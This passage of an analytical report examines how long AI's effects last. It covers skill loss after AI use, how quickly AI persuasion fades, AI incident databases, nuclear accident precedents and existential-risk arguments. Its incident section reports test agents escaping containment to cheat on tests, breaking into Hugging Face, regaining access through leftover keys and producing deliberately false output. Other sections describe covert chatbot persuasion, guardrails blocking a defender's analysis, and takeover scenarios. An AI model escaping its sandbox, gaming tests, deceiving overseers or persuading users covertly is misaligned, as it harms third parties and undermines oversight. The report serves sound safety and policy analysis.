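Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of decay but not the critical threshold, which they call a hypothesis. They also claim that the loss is irreversible, but their equations allow people to relearn slowly even from nothing, so the harm would fade slowly rather than be permanent.

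Their proposed remedy is regular practice without AI. With AI at 0.90, one AI-free day in five raises long-run human capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and two days in five raise it to 0.53, just over half of full capability. But a hospital could try either rule without knowing whether the threshold exists, because practice also slows ordinary skill loss.

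## Do AI's effects on skills and opinions outlast its use?

Models of knowledge collapse depend on assumptions about how much skill people lose while they use AI and how quickly they would regain it. Researchers have begun to check these assumptions by taking the AI away and testing how well people do without it. They have also asked people whether they still hold a view that an AI argued for in a chat weeks or months earlier.

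An effect of AI might fade after one exposure, last as long as people keep using AI, or be irreversible, and each of these claims needs separate evidence. Good evidence shows that when one conversation with AI changes people's opinions, most of the change later fades. Evidence that continued use harms skills is mixed and comes mostly from small studies. Nobody has shown that any effect of AI on skills or opinions is irreversible, and nobody could have yet, because most researchers retested people within minutes or weeks, and the longest follow-up of opinions lasted ten months.

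### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Even a short session with AI can make people perform worse immediately afterwards. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,222 Americans fraction problems or reading questions. About half, chosen at random, could ask OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the answers to the fraction problems. After about ten minutes they lost access without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

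| Task | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment's result is probably too large. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that check with the chatbot's help, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems in that experiment was small enough to be chance.

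How people used the chatbot seems to affect how well they later worked without it. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the chatbot said they mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The two groups of chatbot users had scored similarly at the start, but they chose how to use it, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

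Part of the gap probably reflects missed practice rather than lost skill, because the comparison group had just worked through the earlier problems unaided. Someone who missed ten minutes of practice can make it up the next day. Participants were also paid the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so people with an exam or a job at stake might give up less easily.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) separated learning from loss more clearly by measuring performance before and after the AI help. Their 124 participants used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that revealed where one object belonged, in return for a small deduction from the participant's score.

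The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose in all three groups, by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI help and 1.32 with cheap AI help. The evidence that cheap help slowed improvement is weak, because the result passed only a lenient statistical test. By the end, all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. People who spent more of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference.

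In this experiment, AI seems to have slowed learning without removing any skill people already had. If this continued through years of training, it would be a growth effect and could become large. A 20-minute session cannot show whether it would continue, and neither team retested people the next day. Liu and colleagues cite two trials in real courses with results in the same direction. In one, school pupils who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse without it, though a version designed to guide them rather than give answers did less harm.

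### Doctors before, during and after AI

In the Polish study of bowel examinations, which covered months of ordinary work, doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points after their centres introduced AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points for this fall, based on 1,443 examinations. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients.

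Other doctors have raised serious objections. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, list several:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find.
- The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking.
- Neither the number of growths per examination nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to square with a real loss of skill.

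In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention, for example from scanning each image to exposing more of the bowel wall. That would still be a problem on days without AI, so they recommend regular practice with AI switched off. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to critics that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not to settle the matter.

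*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later Norwegian trial that tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

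| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, they were neither better nor worse than before, after adjustment for the patients they saw. The experienced doctors hardly changed at any stage.

This is the best evidence so far against lasting harm to a professional skill, but it doesn't rule out some harm. The experienced doctors' result is uncertain enough to be consistent with a fall of up to about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. AI also gave the experienced doctors no measurable benefit, so they may never have come to rely on it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill they keep using.

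The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right if doctors look less carefully while AI is part of their routine but recover within months of giving it up. The Polish doctors were still routinely using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. To test this explanation, researchers would need to follow the same doctors during routine AI use and after they stop. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* also calls the findings of another colonoscopy study reassuring.

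None of this covers doctors who learn with AI from their first day. Even the less experienced Norwegians had done at least 100 examinations before the trial began. Some medical educators worry about "never-skilling", in which trainees never acquire the skill. Taking the AI away would not restore an ability these trainees never had, so they would need to be taught it.

### What older tools did over years of use

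The only evidence about many years of use comes from earlier tools, and it is mixed. Margondai and colleagues report that automation left pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation and work out what had gone wrong. Spatial memory declined more steeply over three years in frequent users of satellite navigation.

A review of 79 classroom studies and a later review of 54 both found that pupils who used calculators became better at mathematics. Across 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be partly because people whose minds are already failing give up technology.

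Pupils with calculators still had arithmetic lessons and still had to decide what to calculate. A chatbot can do the whole assignment, including that decision. Chatbots could plausibly do more harm for this reason, but Margondai and colleagues note that the evidence so far comes from early studies with limited methods. The calculator studies also suggest that the outcome depends on how schools teach with a tool as well as on what the tool can do.

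### Ideas that stay alike

In one study of creative work, a benefit of using AI disappeared while a side effect remained. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*When ChatGPT is gone*, 2024) asked 61 students in China to do creative tasks every day for a week, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. All of them worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days, and about half used it on the days in between. A month after the study began, everyone did one more task without it.

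The students with ChatGPT produced more original and more useful ideas than the others while they had it. On the sixth day, their originality score was 40, against 15 for the others. On the seventh day, when they no longer had it, the scores were 18 and 13, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also report no advantage at 30 days, but one of their tables contradicts this, showing slightly more original ideas among the former ChatGPT users.

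The similarity among the students' ideas lasted longer. The researchers used a language model to score how similar the answers were in meaning, where 1 means identical. The two groups scored almost the same on the first day (0.35 and 0.36), but at 30 days former ChatGPT users scored 0.39 and the others 0.33.

A plausible explanation is that the students had picked up habits from ChatGPT, such as going through the same categories in the same order. But the 30-day result comes from a single task about uses for a sponge, and the students may have kept using ChatGPT on their own in the meantime. Treating the 465 pairs of answers as independent would also overstate the certainty of the result, because they all come from the same 31 students. A single follow-up also cannot show whether the similarity was still fading.

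### How fast persuasion fades

Studies have tracked AI's effects on opinions for longer than its effects on skills. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), British adults discussed a political issue with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which tried to change their minds. They gave their views again a month later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants did the same with a wider range of models and gave their views again five to ten months later.

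*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether American Democrats would feel warmer towards Republicans after talking for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. In one test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), people discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably.

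| What the AI changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Political views (GPT-4o) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Political views (several models) | 5–10 months | 14% (from 12.9 points to 1.9) |
| Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 11% (from 9.8 points to 1.0) |
| Views of social media | 3 weeks | 60% (from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations) |

The points are on scales from 0 to 100. The remaining point of warmth could be due to chance, although a second measure, based on how people's answers ranked against each other, put the surviving share at 21% and made chance unlikely. The loss is disappointing because the aim was warmer feelings between political opponents, and it is an example of how AI's welcome effects can fade as quickly as its harmful ones.

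AI's effect on real behaviour also faded. After talking to an AI, people gave an extra 21 pence out of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. About four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

AI's effects on opinions do not seem to fade at a constant rate. If about 40% of an effect survived each month, roughly one ten-thousandth would be left after ten months, but 14% of the effect on political views remained after a median of ten months. The 40% and 14% figures come from experiments that used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a change in opinion disappears within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

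That small part could matter more than the large one. If 11 points of the original shift fade with a half-life of three weeks, they add up to less than one point-year at a 2% discount rate. A point-year is one percentage point of opinion shifted for one year. At the same discount rate, the other 1.9 points add up to nearly 3 point-years if they have a half-life of a year, and to about 52 if they last for 40 years. Nobody knows which duration is closer to the truth, and the 1.9 is itself uncertain, with a range from 0.4 to 3.3.

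Human persuaders, who included champion debaters and professional fundraisers, did not change opinions for longer than chatbots did. Their effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could be due to chance. This evidence gives no reason to think that opinions people take from a chatbot are shallower or fade sooner than those they take from a person.

### Does repeated persuasion build up?

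An effect that fades after one conversation can still persist if the conversations continue. Suppose each conversation shifts a person's view by one point and the shift has a half-life of four weeks, about what the social media test implies. With one conversation a week, the total shift would grow to about six points, where each new conversation would only replace what had faded since the last. It would stay there while the conversations continued and disappear within months after they stopped. This assumes that the tenth conversation persuades as well as the first, which seems unlikely if the arguments are the same.

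Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test of repeated persuasion so far. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the subject fit naturally into the conversation.

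The effect on opinions over the eight weeks was 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one extra vote in a hundred. A single openly persuasive chat had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as large. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time.

The main reason was probably that basic income seldom came up. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics about the economy, four in ten participants never saw an argument about it. But low exposure does not explain everything, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up saw more than twice as many arguments and were no more persuaded.

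Fading may be part of the explanation. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening within a week. These groups used the chatbot differently, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the effect of a passing remark fades within days.

The experiment is good evidence that this kind of quiet persuasion has little effect over two months. It doesn't rule out a larger effect from years of use, or from a chatbot that slanted its answers on every subject. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Elections need separate consideration because a week-long shift in opinion just before a vote can change who governs for years.

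### Signs in whole societies

The knowledge-collapse models concern the knowledge people share, which experiments on individuals don't measure. The most visible change is on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It received around 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and a few thousand in December 2025.

That fall had begun years before chatbots, so AI caused only part of it. To isolate AI's effect, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to use, and with mathematics forums, where it was less helpful at the time. They estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about a quarter within six months.

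The fall in questions has occurred while people continue to use chatbots, and it has grown as chatbots have improved. Whether it would reverse without them is unknown, because programmers still have access to them. Even if the questions returned, the volunteers who used to answer them might not. Fewer questions also need not mean less shared knowledge, since many were near-duplicates that a chatbot can answer from old posts, and some discussion has moved elsewhere. The important loss is of answers to new problems, which a count of questions does not measure.

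Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has data on a different worry, that people hand their judgement over to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them individually. They looked for chats in which Claude could give users a false picture of reality, make moral judgements for them, or script personal decisions such as how to end a relationship. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a serious risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

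Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with at least a moderate risk rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm, such as users regretting a message that Claude had written for them, increased in the summer and then declined.

The researchers do not know why the risk rose. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have begun to rate their chats. Improvements to Claude may also have left users with fewer simple errors to complain about, making personal conversations a larger share of the ratings. The data also cannot show how long any effect lasts, because the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Users gave these risky conversations better ratings than average, so a company that trained its chatbot to win approval could make the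 problem worse over time.

### Do people adapt?

The British government suggested that people might turn to sources they already trust as other information becomes less reliable. A German newspaper, the Süddeutsche Zeitung, tested something close to this by giving randomly chosen readers an exercise showing how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-made ones. In 2025 Filipe Campante and colleagues reported that these readers then trusted the news slightly less, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung. But they visited its website 2.5% more often over the next few days, and five months later the paper had kept 1.1% more of them as subscribers.

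So trust and use can move in opposite directions. Neither a survey taken the next day nor a count of subscribers would have recorded both the damage to trust and the recovery in use. But these readers already relied on a newspaper, and people who don't might respond to fakes by ignoring the news altogether.

Velez and colleagues found a weaker sign of adaptation. Participants who used the secretly persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other participants during the study. If users leave persuasive chatbots, companies have a commercial reason not to build them.

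People can adapt only to what they notice, and false claims in conversation are easy to miss. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims that persuaders made in their 2026 experiments. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up. People also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

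## What do AI accidents leave behind?

Experiments on AI's effects usually end after weeks or months. Accidents can be easier to follow, because investigators can often establish when one began, what it damaged and when someone repaired the damage. Even after the repair, the cause may remain and lead to more accidents, and the lawsuits and rules that follow may last for years.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

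In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents escaped the isolated test environment and looked for ways to cheat, including at Hugging Face, which they thought might hold the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the 700 attackers belonged to a group of about 1,200 agents that helped each other over a message board. The attack took up roughly two and a half days of the six-day effort, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

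The direct damage was limited. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private collections of code. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they also got into five customer datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), by 16 July, three days after the attack ended, the company had fixed the security flaw, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Nobody can make the copied data secret again, but the agents were looking for test answers, so the lasting harm from the copies is probably small.

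The cause was harder to remove, as OpenAI's own timeline shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees some of this |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of a shared software service, and takes it offline |
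| 7 July | Testing resumes after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents start to get out again, through a different weakness |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents running on another model find keys left over from the earlier attack and regain control of the service |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and starts to contain them |

The agents began to escape again a day after testing resumed, because OpenAI had closed one security hole but left them with the same goals and abilities. By 19 July, what earlier agents had left behind was making the next intrusion easier, so the harm was compounding on a small scale.

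OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible test tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that misled other agents. If that is right, removing any one of these might prevent a repeat. The company has since tightened its controls and shut down the research model that did most of the damage.

There is more evidence that such break-ins will recur. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude also reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement on the break-in that it expected such incidents to become more common. Axios' *AI's agent containment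 problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent them.

Many of the 80 incidents may have been minor. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. But California alleges that similar attacks have come to light since, including one on foreign government health databases. Break-ins by agents therefore look like a recurring harm.

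The response could outlast both the damage and the repairs. It began with a six-day investigation at OpenAI by Wijk and two colleagues, who studied almost nothing outside the week of 7–13 July. Their agreement with the company excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the planned remedies, so they could explain how the agents behaved but not whether OpenAI had removed the cause. METR, the research group that led the investigation, now wants future investigators to be able to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

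California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The civil penalty is only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Eighty violations by each of the two named defendants would cost $400,000 in total, although a court could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more, because it could bind the company for years.

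The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October, and in early December it was still assessing their replies. Stanciuc writes that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the EU's AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt it covers accidents during internal tests.

### The PHP flaws

A second alarm, in October, concerned PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, including those built with WordPress. The Next Web reported that month that security researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and that its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. This is a borderline case of an AI accident, since people wrote the faulty code and the researchers used AI as intended, to help defenders.

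Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October and reports mass activity soon after the fixes came out. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among the organisations that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

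The direct damage is uncertain. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on 26 October that attackers were using the flaws, and *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it gave government agencies until that Thursday to deal with them. A day later, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the feared mass exploitation did not seem to have happened, though the number of successful attacks was unclear. Attempts are easy to count, but a successful intruder may stay hidden, and installing a fix does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

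Part of the cause also remained. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a new flaw that reopened the same route for attackers.

The broader cause is that old software contains many undiscovered flaws and AI makes them quicker to find. This cause may weaken over time, because a flaw that everybody has fixed is gone for good. If a program contains 64 serious flaws and auditors find half of the remaining ones each year, they will find 32 in the first year, 16 in the second and 8 in the third, giving the alarms a half-life of one year. The alarms will decline only if new code adds flaws more slowly than auditors find them and site owners install the fixes. A site that nobody updates becomes less safe with every announcement, because attackers learn about the flaw.

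### How often do AI accidents recur?

Several organisations keep lists of AI accidents. One list, the AI Incident Database, collects news reports of harm, or near harm, that involves AI. Its incident count is a poor measure of how often accidents recur, because it treats some repeats as "variants" of an earlier incident. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed this category in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. They define a variant as an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. The category is useful for a chatbot that can make the same mistake thousands of times, but it also means that a harm which happens a thousand times may add only one to the count.

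The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts that database's entries by type and severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, describe its contents on 10 June 2026:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 567 |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 314 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 |
| Misinformation | 196 |
| Privacy and security | 112 |
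| Human-computer interaction | 42 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 |
| **Total** | **1,498** |

People's overreliance on AI belongs under human-computer interaction, and lost jobs belong under socioeconomic harm. Together these two types make up 4% of the total. This small share doesn't show that such harms are rare, because the database depends on news reports, and journalists are less likely to report a gradual change, such as doctors slowly losing a skill, than a sudden event such as a break-in.

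The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that also draws on news reports. It counts hazards (dangers that have not yet caused harm) as well as incidents, so its totals cannot be compared with those of the other two. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that public databases now list thousands of incidents but capture only a fraction of all AI harms. Because these databases rely on news reports, they favour sudden, dramatic events covered in English.

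The count can rise steeply without AI becoming more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the count depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how much of the harm people report. If use triples, harm per use halves and the share reported doubles, the count triples. Total harm rises by only half, and each use is safer than before.

Their own test shows how unstable the numbers can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, with one case each, and 12 entries for 2025, which they estimated to cover between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three reported safety tests. Most of the estimated cases probably come from the other three, which were composite accounts, including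 one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous chatbots had become.

Incident counts also depend on how an incident is defined. The AI Incident Database has reworded its definition since it began, and its introduction of variants changed what gets a separate entry. Differing definitions may also partly explain the gap between the 27 incidents OpenAI disclosed and the 80 California alleges.

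Mandatory incident reports would be better evidence than news stories. The EU and California already require some companies to report serious incidents, but neither requires the authorities to publish the reports.

These databases are of little help in judging whether harm lasts. The MIT tracker has 30 severity ratings for each incident, covering ten kinds of harm, along with fields for the number of people affected and for missing information. Giudici and colleagues describe no field for how long the harm lasted or whether anybody could reverse it. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are not designed to follow victims over time. Most news reports appear within days or weeks of an accident, too early for anyone to know whether the harm will last. A follow-up entry a year later, recording whether the victim had recovered and whether the same thing had happened again, would take little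 work and be more useful than another severity rating.

### What followed Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

AI accidents are too recent to show how long responses to them last, but two nuclear accidents are old enough to show how long such responses can last. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the two million people nearby received a smaller radiation dose, on average, than a chest X-ray gives. The clean-up took about 14 years and cost about $1 billion.

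After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded better training and control rooms across the nuclear industry, and the companies set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) examined the cost of 175 nuclear accidents and incidents worldwide and found that the median cost fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, and that costly accidents became less frequent after Chernobyl. Better technology and more experience may explain part of both changes.

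The Three Mile Island accident probably sped up a decline in US reactor construction that had already begun, though many people blame it for ending construction. Electricity companies had sharply cut their orders for reactors by the mid-1970s, as growth in demand slowed. Construction costs had also more than doubled for reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, according to research by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus.

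The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 did far more direct harm. About 30 people died within months, and the authorities eventually moved around 350,000 from their homes. A group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated in 2005 that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would die of radiation-induced disease, and other estimates are much higher. The contamination is still fading, since caesium-137, one of the main contaminants, has a half-life of 30 years and about 40% of it remains after four decades.

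Countries responded to the Chernobyl accident in very different ways. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and their last reactors closed in 1990, while France kept building new ones. Even the other reactors at Chernobyl kept producing electricity, the last of them until 2000. The size of an accident is therefore a poor guide to how much policy will change.

The policy changes that followed Chernobyl may have done more harm than the radiation. The economists Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimate that the accident led democracies to build fewer reactors and burn more fossil fuel, and that the extra air pollution took far more years of life than the accident did. Their estimate depends on how many reactors those countries would otherwise have built, which is uncertain because the number of new projects worldwide had already peaked in 1976.

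### Do warning shots help?

A warning shot is an accident serious enough to reveal a danger but small enough for people to recover and act on what they learned. Some people working on AI safety hope that such accidents will prompt useful rules before a worse one happens. The improvement in nuclear safety after 1979 supports this hope, and so does OpenAI's decision to shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. California might not have sued, and the Commission might not have asked its questions, without that attack.

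Other people expect warnings to pass without much change. OpenAI's timeline supports this view. Staff saw signs of trouble in May, June and early July, yet testing continued or soon resumed. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". One possible reason is that more capable agents could hide what they do. In more than 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had deliberately produced false output for their commands. These trials were crude and easy to notice, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but more skilful agents might leave less evidence.

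Warning shots can also lead to bad rules. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The company had to run a freely downloadable model on its own computers instead. A law that only required stricter guardrails could slow the next victim's recovery, even though it would sound like a sensible response to the break-in.

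The nuclear record suggests that accidents work best as warnings when investigators can establish the cause and the whole industry expects to suffer from another one. After Three Mile Island, every American reactor owner knew that one more meltdown could close all their plants. AI companies have less reason to police each other, since customers may move to a competitor after a break-in. Outside investigators have also had only a limited view of what went wrong. Unless one of these changes, useful rules seem less likely than they were in 1979, though the lawsuit may bring out more of the facts.

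### Accidents larger than any so far

Ordinary nuclear accidents became cheaper after Three Mile Island, but the worst ones did not. Wheatley and colleagues found that Chernobyl and the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that most events are small but a few are so large that they make up most of the total.

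One estimate for nuclear accidents after 1979 is that the chance of a cost above x falls in proportion to x^(−α), with α between 0.5 and 0.6. On that estimate, an accident that breaks the cost record has a 25–32% chance of costing at least ten times the old record.

Nobody has measured the tail of the severity distribution for AI accidents, and the MIT tracker's ratings are too coarse to measure it because they only rank harms as more or less severe. But the chance of a new worst accident does not depend on the shape of the tail. If the tracker's 1,498 incidents and the next 1,498 all came from the same process, there would be an even chance that the worst was among the next 1,498. The real chance is probably higher because AI systems are becoming more capable and more widely used.

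Quick recovery from the accidents so far is weak evidence that recovery from a much larger one would also be quick. Hugging Face repaired its systems in days with the help of outside specialists, a working internet and undamaged AI tools. An attack on many companies at once could overwhelm the specialists and disable the tools, so recovery could take much longer even if each company suffered no more damage than Hugging Face. The largest accidents that people worry about, such as an AI takeover, might allow no recovery at all.

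## Which AI outcomes would allow no recovery?

Philosophers use the term "existential catastrophe" for an outcome from which humanity could never recover. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses Toby Ord's definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's examples include extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopian dictatorship. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes a similar definition from Nick Bostrom, which covers all intelligent life that began on Earth. By either definition, a permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. A war that killed a billion people would not be one if later generations rebuilt.

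Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction and irreversible collapse from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the long-run future, though they may remain prosperous. They point out that evidence for one step towards such an outcome is not evidence for the whole path. Showing that AI can cause a disaster, for example, does not show that the survivors could never rebuild.

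None of these outcomes has happened, so the case for each depends on argument and indirect evidence. Writers on AI describe three ways they could happen: one overwhelming event, many smaller harms that add up, and a regime that makes itself permanent.

### One overwhelming event

The decisive hypothesis concerns an abrupt event, usually the arrival of a superintelligence that people cannot control. In Bostrom's best-known illustration, somebody tells such an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills people so that they cannot switch it off and uses everything within reach as raw material.

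The example combines two ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that an AI can be extremely intelligent and have any goal, including a pointless one. The instrumental convergence thesis is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so AIs with very different goals might all try to gain power. Kasirzadeh adds that such a system would face no natural limit like the one a shortage of prey places on the number of predators.

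The break-in at Hugging Face fits instrumental convergence on a small scale, since agents looking for test answers took over servers along the way. But the company repaired its systems within days, so the incident is no evidence for the later steps of a takeover. Bales mentions other reasons to doubt that a takeover would happen. Future AI may not seek power so single-mindedly or may not be capable enough to seize it, and people would have their own AI tools to help them resist.

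Extinction would require even more than a takeover. People live in many places and very different conditions, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and adapt would fail.

Human extinction might also not be the end of intelligent life in this part of the universe. William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. On those figures, the chance that it would stay empty is only about a quarter. Similarly, an AI that overthrew humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own. The deaths would be permanent in any case, but how much these outcomes matter in the very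 long run depends on whether the replacements would be worse than a human civilisation.

### Small harms that weaken a society

Kasirzadeh describes a different route in the accumulative hypothesis, where AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually make society less resilient, until a modest trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

The shallow lake that can be clear or green shows how this could work. With a loss rate of 0.52 and a steady phosphorus load of 0.05, a spill must reach about 0.45 to turn the clear lake green. If the load slowly rises to 0.07, the lake still looks fairly clear, but a spill of about 0.17 is enough. Somebody who investigated only the spill would miss the rise in load, which is most of the explanation.

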